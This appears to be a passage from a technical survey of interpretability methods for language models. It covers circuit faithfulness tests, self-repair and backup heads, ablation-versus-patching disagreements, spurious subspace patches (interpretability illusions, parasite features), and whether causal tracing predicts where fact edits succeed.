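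| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, EAP-IG circuits | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Necessity, RelP circuits | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG circuits | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP circuits | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |

Switching the replacement changed the results little, with a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks between the drops in accuracy under the two ablations. Switching the search method, however, changed necessity by a factor of four or five. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (where 1 means identical), less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

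The agreement between zero and mean ablation is consistent with Miller and colleagues' findings. Li and Subramani removed a small part of each network, while a faithfulness test removes nearly all of it, so the replacement values can disrupt the network much more.

The low specificity gaps mean that removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. A necessity test alone would have missed this, because the circuits were important. They consisted largely of the same MLPs, which many tasks seem to need. Circuits made of single neurons had much larger gaps, 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, but were far less consistent. A task's neuron-level circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt, compared with 89% (EAP-IG) or 78% (RelP) for circuits of heads and MLPs. Both levels had exceptions. Removing the neuron-level IOI circuit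 did not affect IOI accuracy. The heads and MLPs found only in the addition circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### How many prompts a claim needs

Even with a fixed protocol, a score from a limited number of prompts can be wrong by chance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to false claims about circuits. The experiments replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a second prompt with a different answer, and counted a success if the model then preferred the second answer. A set is sufficient if its success rate exceeds a threshold, such as 90%, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

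By this definition, GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI has three heads, while the circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26. The two counts are compatible because three heads at the last token are enough to carry the answer, but other heads have to compute it first.

Researchers usually estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. On 100 prompts, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a set whose true rate is 89.5% will often appear to pass. He and colleagues found that when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

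Their alternative adds up the evidence prompt by prompt and accepts a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of a false claim below 5%, no matter when the experiment stops. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so a set that clears it by 1 point needs about four times as many as a set that clears it by 2. They applied this test to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, after registering each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need. The test confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more interventions, because the test must rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one model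 took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

These guarantees apply only to the intervention, prompts and threshold that define the claim. He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained identically except for the random seed. Each needed two heads for IOI at a 90% threshold, but some needed three at 95%.

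## Redundancy and self-repair

Ablating an important component can have almost no effect, because other parts of the network do the same work or take it over. In two toy networks, heads A and B both output 3 on some prompt, and a researcher ablates a head by setting its output to zero. The first network's score is the larger of the two outputs, so either head is enough, and ablating one leaves the score at 3. The second network's score is the smaller of the two, so the network needs both heads, and ablating either one lowers the score to 0.

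| Heads set to zero | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the first network each single ablation has an effect of 0, so a researcher who ran only single ablations would conclude that neither head matters. Only ablating both heads shows that the whole score depends on them. In the second network each single ablation has an effect of 3, so adding the two effects attributes 6 points to the heads when the score is only 3.

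The interaction, the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, distinguishes the two cases. It is 3 − (0 + 0) = +3 when either head is enough and 3 − (3 + 3) = −3 when the network needs both. If the score were A + B, the interaction would be 0 and the single ablations would be enough to predict the joint effect.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Redundant components need not be active at the same time. Suppose the score is A + B, and B is a later head that outputs 3 − A. On an ordinary run, A outputs 3 and B outputs 0. If the researcher zeroes A, B outputs 3 and the score stays the same. The ablation results match those of the first toy network, but here B contributes nothing to the score on ordinary runs. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

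Wang and colleagues encountered self-repair when ablating all three name movers did little harm to GPT-2 small. They searched the ablated model for heads that now affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Without the ablation, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

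Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads take over from the name movers on their own IOI prompts. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each alone.

A circuit with only one of two redundant paths performs as well as the whole model, so a faithfulness test cannot detect the missing path. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. A simpler circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit. But the simpler circuit failed the completeness test, because it stopped working when Wang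 and colleagues removed whole classes of heads, while the full model kept working.

The 26-head circuit passed the test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built a set one head at a time, choosing heads to widen the gap between circuit and model, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even with its backup heads included, the circuit left out something the model could use.

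### Self-repair across whole models

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed its backup behaviour because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. The model may have learned to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

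"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers ablated one layer at a time, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts. They also calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, not counting its influence on later layers. At most layers, ablation reduced the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it also deprived later layers of information, which would be expected to reduce the logit further.

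After the ablation, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

Ablating a head can have a smaller measured effect because a later MLP stops cancelling part of the head's output, a mechanism researchers call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small drop is easy to misread as another component taking over the head's job.

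Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for others, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Their measure is:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" averaged this for each head over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the logit.

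Part of this repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its size, amplifies what remains, as in Drori's pruned circuits. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then:

change in the logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the direct effect

If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the rescaling factor r is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

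The choice of replacement also affects these results. For one head in Pythia-160M, r was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

A few neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair, often through anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But different neurons helped on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

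Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery still partly works despite self-repair. It only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and components differ so much in importance that even a large underestimate rarely changes how one is classified. Misclassification is more likely for borderline components and in narrow tasks such as IOI, where repair can be nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda also noticed that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired.

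### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the claim that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component beforehand, and that the results look noisy because each ablation changes the signal by a different, uncontrolled amount.

They measure that amount as the dose described earlier, λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ, where Δ is the partner prompt's activation minus the original activation.

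Suppose the activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −4. Leaving the activation at 4 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × 2 / (−4) = −1, which inverts the signal because the component outputs zero for the opposite answer. Removing the signal requires setting the activation to 2, which gives a dose of 0.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each dose. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt, with the earlier component held at the matching dose, and recorded how far the model's margin for the right answer fell. Their proposed law for this contribution, E, is:

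E = own + γ × λ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier component, and γ is the strength of the link between the earlier and later components. The later component is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the signal.

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, both constants are close to −0.4, so its contribution is about −0.8 on an ordinary run, −0.4 at a dose of 0, and 0 at a dose of −1. An ablation that results in a dose of −1 only stops the neuron from working against the right answer, but the 0.8 rise in its contribution makes the neuron appear to compensate for the ablation.

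#### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false judgements, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured how other directions responded. They had used the weights alone to choose directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong".

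Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 followed the law by the study's criterion, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion requires only that γ differ reliably from zero, so these 68 directions respond to the dose, but not necessarily linearly. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each straight line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variance for Llama, 90% for Qwen, 80% for Gemma and 65% for Mistral, and the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. A quadratic curve through the same three points did better, with about a sixth of the straight lines' total misfit. The response is smooth and nearly straight, with a small but measurable curve.

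This is evidence against a backup that stays off until the main component fails, since such a backup would show a flat response followed by a jump. It doesn't rule one out, because the fitted points are averages over hundreds of prompts, and jumps at a different dose on each prompt could average out to a smooth line.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the IOI circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the model, task and heads. They varied the dose on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They were five backup name movers, name mover 10.0, and negative name mover 10.7, whose slope was seven times the next largest. Much of the IOI circuit's resilience may therefore come from one head that normally suppresses the answer and does so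 less when the signal weakens.

Two other backup heads barely responded. The last of the ten, 11.10, had a curved response, which became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers. This supports their explanation that 11.10 responded to the name movers largely through 10.7.

The dose account could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw. Mean ablation of the two name movers gave an average dose near 0, but the dose exceeded 1 in size on 40% of the sentence pairs for head 9.6 and on 8% for head 9.9. The two studies disagree about normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked. One likely reason is that swapping in a value from a matched prompt need not shrink the residual stream, whereas a value from unrelated text usually does.

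The law holds only for doses of magnitude up to 1. The true-or-false task has a one-word answer, so the results may not carry over to longer generated text. Ahmad and colleagues looked only at directions with readable, truth-related words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other directions. The IOI test covers only ten heads in one small model.

### When weight ablation and patching disagree

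A researcher can also ablate a component by editing its weights, which changes the network on every input, instead of patching its activation during one run. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) asked when the two methods should agree and showed that they can give opposite answers even without self-repair.

In the theory, a network's score is the sum of its components' contributions, and its decision depends only on the sign of the score. If two components each contribute +1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, the score is +2 on A and −1 on B, and both decisions are right. The table shows the effects of intervening on the first component during a run on prompt B.

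| Intervention on component 1 | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score on B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Right |
| Patch in its value from prompt A | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Wrong |
| Delete its contribution | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Right |

The second component gives the same results. Patching suggests that either component can control the decision by itself, while ablation suggests that the network needs neither. Both measurements are correct. Patching moves the score by the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, here 1.5, while ablation moves it by the size of the component's current value, here 0.5. Either amount can be large when the other is small, so a component can look vital by one method and dispensable by the other. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the patch is a dose of −1 and the ablation is a dose of +⅓, which means that ablation leaves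 a third of the signal in place.

One method replaces a component's activation with nothing, and the other replaces it with the value from another prompt. Their disagreement does not come from one editing weights and the other editing activations, because Khemais proves that editing one component's weights gives exactly the same result as making the matching change to its activation.

Khemais looked for the same pattern in small transformers trained to look up the value paired with a key. A marker showed whether the prompt gave the key directly or in a code the network had to decode first. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer 85% of the time and slightly overshot the target score, with a median recovery of 104%. The network still answered 57% of prompts correctly when the weights feeding that site were ablated.

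Removing more of the network can also produce the opposite error instead of making the first one worse. In another of these networks, ablating one head made it wrongly decode 93% of the keys that were already real, while it still handled 96% of the coded ones correctly. When Khemais ablated the same head together with the MLP in its block, the network treated 98% of the coded keys as real and handled nearly all the real ones correctly. A researcher who tried only one of these ablations would draw the wrong conclusion about which kind of prompt depends on these components.

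The theory assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, which is false when an MLP takes the output of an ablated head as input. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions were worse where this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). Khemais first found a threshold that cleanly separated good predictions from bad in 14 of the ablations, but withdrew it when it failed on the other 25. A companion analysis, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), found sizeable interactions between heads and MLPs in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. It treats joint ablation and patching as different operations, so a gap between their results does not mean that one is a failed estimate of the other.

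### Joint ablations and their cost

The direct way to find redundancy is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing pairs can still miss redundancy, because if any one of three heads can do a job, performance on it drops only when all three are removed.

A complete test of three components takes seven ablations: three singles, three pairs and the triple. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this for eight triplets of features in a model of cell biology. It uses "redundancy" to mean that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, whereas components that back each other up have a joint effect larger than that sum. Readers therefore need the single and joint effects to interpret the label.

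Ablating a whole group at once takes much less computation. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained transformers to sort, using ten random seeds, and ablated a set of components singly and then together. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points in the single ablations and 43.8 points in the joint one. Across seeds, the joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points, and the 73-point loss was all the accuracy that network had. If the 3.1-point figure is an average per component, part of the 14-fold gap would appear even if the effects added up.

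Large groups also need a control, as the group ablations in MambaVision showed, because removing many components does some general damage. Researchers also need to choose the group in advance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* chose its group from the weights alone, then compared the damage from ablating five known induction heads, the rest of their group and the whole group. It found redundant heads that single ablations had missed, and it repeated the comparison in six models.

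Gong and colleagues give a way to find backups without trying every combination of heads. The researcher names a main set of heads, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other head twice, once with the main set intact and once with it removed. A backup is a head whose ablation has a larger effect when the main set is gone. Ablating heads only in the intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing, because removing either one has no effect. For GPT-2 small, the method takes 284 runs per batch of prompts, two of them shared and two for each of the 141 other heads.

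This method ranked a random head from the eight known backups above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score fell to 40%, worse than chance, so the method's success depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

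They also checked that the selected heads did the repairing. After ablating the name movers, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs so that they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 tests on four mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the main set in advance, so it can only complete a circuit that is already partly known.

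Another option is to remove a whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four language models for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The second search used the same method and score and found almost nothing, which is some evidence that these circuits have no compact backup. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many more connections, or one that a different score or dataset would reveal.

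## Subspace interventions that create their own effect

Most of the ablations described so far replace the whole output of a neuron, head or layer. A researcher can also patch an activation along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. There are too many directions to try them all, so researchers usually train a program to find one that changes the output as intended. The program can find a direction that has this effect even though the network does not use it.

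### Patching along a direction

Write *b* for a component's activation on the current prompt, *a* for its activation on a second prompt, and *v* for a direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·a measures how far *a* extends along *v*. The patch is:

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The patched activation matches *a* along *v* and *b* in every perpendicular direction. If a = (7, 1), b = (2, 5) and v = (1, 0), the patched activation is (7, 5). Patching along this *v* replaces the value of a single neuron, while patching along most other directions changes many neurons.

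*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which finds such directions by training. The researcher starts with an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. Suppose the input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A plausible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches. On the input D D E F, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". If the algorithm instead takes its value for the left pair from the input G H I I, where that pair doesn't match, the answer becomes "yes".

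DAS searches for a rotation of the activation vector for which patching one or more of the rotated coordinates from the second input makes the network answer "yes" too. It learns the rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. The 2023 study reported perfect alignment on an equality task and on a task about whether one word's meaning implies another's. But in the second task, the representation it found could be split further into representations of the individual words.

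The training objective depends only on the final output, so any direction that produces the right answer satisfies it, whatever route the change takes through the network.

### A patch that switches on an unused direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) showed how this can go wrong. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 on the second prompt and −1 on the current one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, though a later layer would add four times its value to the score. The component therefore contributes nothing to the score on any ordinary run.

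Now let a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a = 1/√2 and v·b = −1/√2, so the difference is √2, and:

patched = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole component | (1, 0) | 0 |
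| The direction v | (0, 1) | 4 |

The patch moves the activation along *v* by an amount that depends on how much the prompts differ in the first number. Because *v* is slanted, part of that movement changes the second number, which was always zero before the patch and now drives the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They call the result an illusion because the patch appears to show where the network stores the difference between the prompts.

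Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads cause the name movers to avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes which position to avoid. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store", aiming to make the model answer with the repeated name. They searched once in the layer 8 MLP neurons and once in the residual stream after that layer.

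The neurons of an MLP affect later layers only through a matrix that maps their activations to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP but only 768 dimensions in the stream, so many patterns of activations give the same output. Changes in activation that don't alter the output form the matrix's null space. Makelov and colleagues split each trained direction into a part in the null space and a remainder, and patched along the remainder alone. For directions in the residual stream, in place of the null space they used the part of the stream that does not directly affect where the name movers attend.

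| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of 100% would leave the model neutral between the names, and a larger drop means it prefers the wrong name. Swapping the activation along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that cannot influence later layers on its own. The direction in the residual stream passed both comparisons. Another direction, which Makelov and colleagues derived from the name movers' attention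 without using DAS, had similar effects.

The location matters because information can bypass an MLP through the residual stream. The stream is a bottleneck because, at a given token, information from earlier layers can reach later ones only through it.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along these directions often made the model give the other fact's answer. The change disappeared when they removed the null-space part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

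They expect the problem to be common wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. For almost any signal, some pattern of the MLP's neurons can write it into the stream, and the MLP's activations will usually contain some of the information passing through the stream. This argument is informal, and they tested only the two tasks.

### The dispute over the null space

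Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The activations a network produces on real inputs need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix, so a direction that accurately describes them can have a component in that null space.

Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the null-space part of this direction and patching along what remains raises the output only to 1.8. By the test that Makelov and colleagues used, patching the third unit would therefore count as an illusion.

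This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length of about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the direction and say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in their example it removes the discrepancy. The example can't support the test either, because the network has a single output number, so every direction with any effect passes after rescaling. The general point about geometry still holds. A drop after removing the null-space part is a reason to suspect that a direction is spurious, but it doesn't prove it.

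Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they regard this as finding nothing. Their own earlier work on the language model Alpaca reached an accuracy of around 85%. They distrust the drop in logit difference as a measure because it can be large even when the answer doesn't change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In the factual recall experiment, each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on that same pair, so it may amount to nothing more than "give the other prompt's answer".

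The two groups agree that the MLP in GPT-2 small carries hardly any information about name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, the direction in the residual stream scored 70% and the one in the MLP 4%. Geiger, a coauthor of the reply, also coauthored the version of the disputed paper published at ICLR in 2024. The groups still disagree about how easily a careful researcher would be misled. Someone who required high accuracy on new examples would have rejected the MLP direction, but someone who relied on the 46.7% drop might not have. The reply offers no other explanation for the failure of the whole-MLP patch, which is the clearest sign that the direction had created its own effect.

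### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

DAS uses only rotations. Some networks may store information in ways that no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to allow more flexible transformations, called alignment maps. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these maps only have to be reversible, then under mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

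Two of these assumptions matter most. Each hidden state must preserve all information about the input, and every possible answer must be produced by some hidden state. A powerful enough map can then recover the inputs from the hidden states, compute the algorithm's answer, and build a hidden state that produces that answer. The map carries out the algorithm, so the network only has to decode the result.

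The experiments went further than the theorem, since the maps also fitted networks that cannot do the task. One experiment tried to align Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, on the IOI task, with an algorithm that first decides which of two sentence patterns the prompt follows. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size and reached 100% alignment even with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their score followed the model's ability more closely during training. On the equality task, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the first. This difference, which could be taken as evidence of where the network computes equality, disappeared with non-linear maps.

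Sutter and colleagues describe the proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which new data can reveal. The non-linear map scored poorly when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in the training sentences. The other defence is to restrict the map. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the information linearly, but admit that they have no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate complex one.

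### Parasite features

Linear maps can also create the effect they appear to find. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a map that joins a direction separating the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They begin with a rule that no competent English model follows, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

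Suppose a layer holds two numbers. One records gender, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The other controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". The state is (−1, −1) for the man and (1, −1) for the woman, since both subjects are singular. A rotation measures the difference between two activations along the same direction in which it then makes the change. A general linear map can use one direction, *r*, to measure the difference and another, *w*, to make the change:

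patched = b + (r·a − r·b) w

With r = (1, 0), which measures gender, and w = (1, 1), patching from the woman into the man gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The verb coordinate is now positive and the model continues with "are", as the false rule predicts. The rotation from the earlier example, v = (1, 1)/√2, would give (0, 0) and leave the verb undecided. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the gap between the two groups of inputs along the first direction is large enough, relative to the spread within each group, for the change to push the output across its boundary.

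They then searched for these maps in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is barely more flexible than ordinary DAS. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, the map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences, most strongly in layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Their other main experiment looked for a feature seriously proposed in the MIB benchmark, a possible variable for the carry in addition. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If a model stores this carry in a variable, patching that variable from "18 + 11", which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of these sums correctly, but searches using rotations had failed to find the variable. Using the more flexible map,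 they found one that controlled the answer as predicted, with the best results in layer 20.

Three results suggest that this variable is spurious:

- **Steering by other amounts:** The same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each. No method of addition needs a carry worth 7.
- **Ablation:** Removing the two coordinates from the residual stream lowered accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random ones left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13.
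- **The layout of the two coordinates:** Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For genuine agreement between a subject and its verb, the two directions lined up, and the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce "is" and "are".

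Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation's small effect is inconclusive, because self-repair could hide the damage. The model may also represent the carry in a non-linear form that these maps cannot detect.

Some defences against the 2023 illusion don't work against parasite features. The direction that separates the inputs can lie outside the null space and be a real feature that the network uses for something else, as gender is when the model chooses between "he" and "she". Wu and colleagues' defence of the null space therefore doesn't apply. The steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs, so the patched state may be one that the network often reaches, though not from these prompts. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps in the residual stream, so the bottleneck that Makelov and colleagues recommend doesn't protect against parasite features.

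Testing on new data doesn't always expose a spurious effect either. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, a patch made the topic of a sentence (food or entertainment) control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. Even on sentences with nouns and adjectives absent from training, the patch made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other, on average.

### Checks on a trained direction

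The easiest check is to patch the whole component, which showed that the MLP direction in the IOI task created its own effect. This check cannot detect a parasite feature in the residual stream, because the whole activation there carries every difference between the prompts, so patching it should work anyway. Makelov and colleagues also traced their residual-stream direction backwards and forwards. They confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to it and that its value differs strongly between the two name orders on unmodified runs. These tests don't rely on the patch, so a direction that creates its own effect is less likely to pass them.

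Wu and colleagues ask for many training pairs, a separate test set, and a score that counts changed answers. The steering test from *Parasite Features* adds an easily copied control. The researcher trains the same kind of map on a rule that the network cannot plausibly follow, such as a carry worth 7, and discounts the original result if that rule fits as well.

Grant and colleagues instead add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to ones the network produces naturally. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the distance from natural states without lowering the accuracy of the patches. In small synthetic tasks, a version that penalised only the directions under study also made patches work better on inputs outside the training range. The penalty should discourage the use of dormant directions, but a parasite feature that moves the activation to a natural state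 could go unpenalised.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often support a claim about where a network stores something by editing that place and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact they ran causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores a few layers at a time. They then used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model state a false fact, such as a wrong location for a university, and repeated the edit at nine layers.

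If tracing shows where to edit, the edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
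| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noisy subject, which is close to what tracing does.

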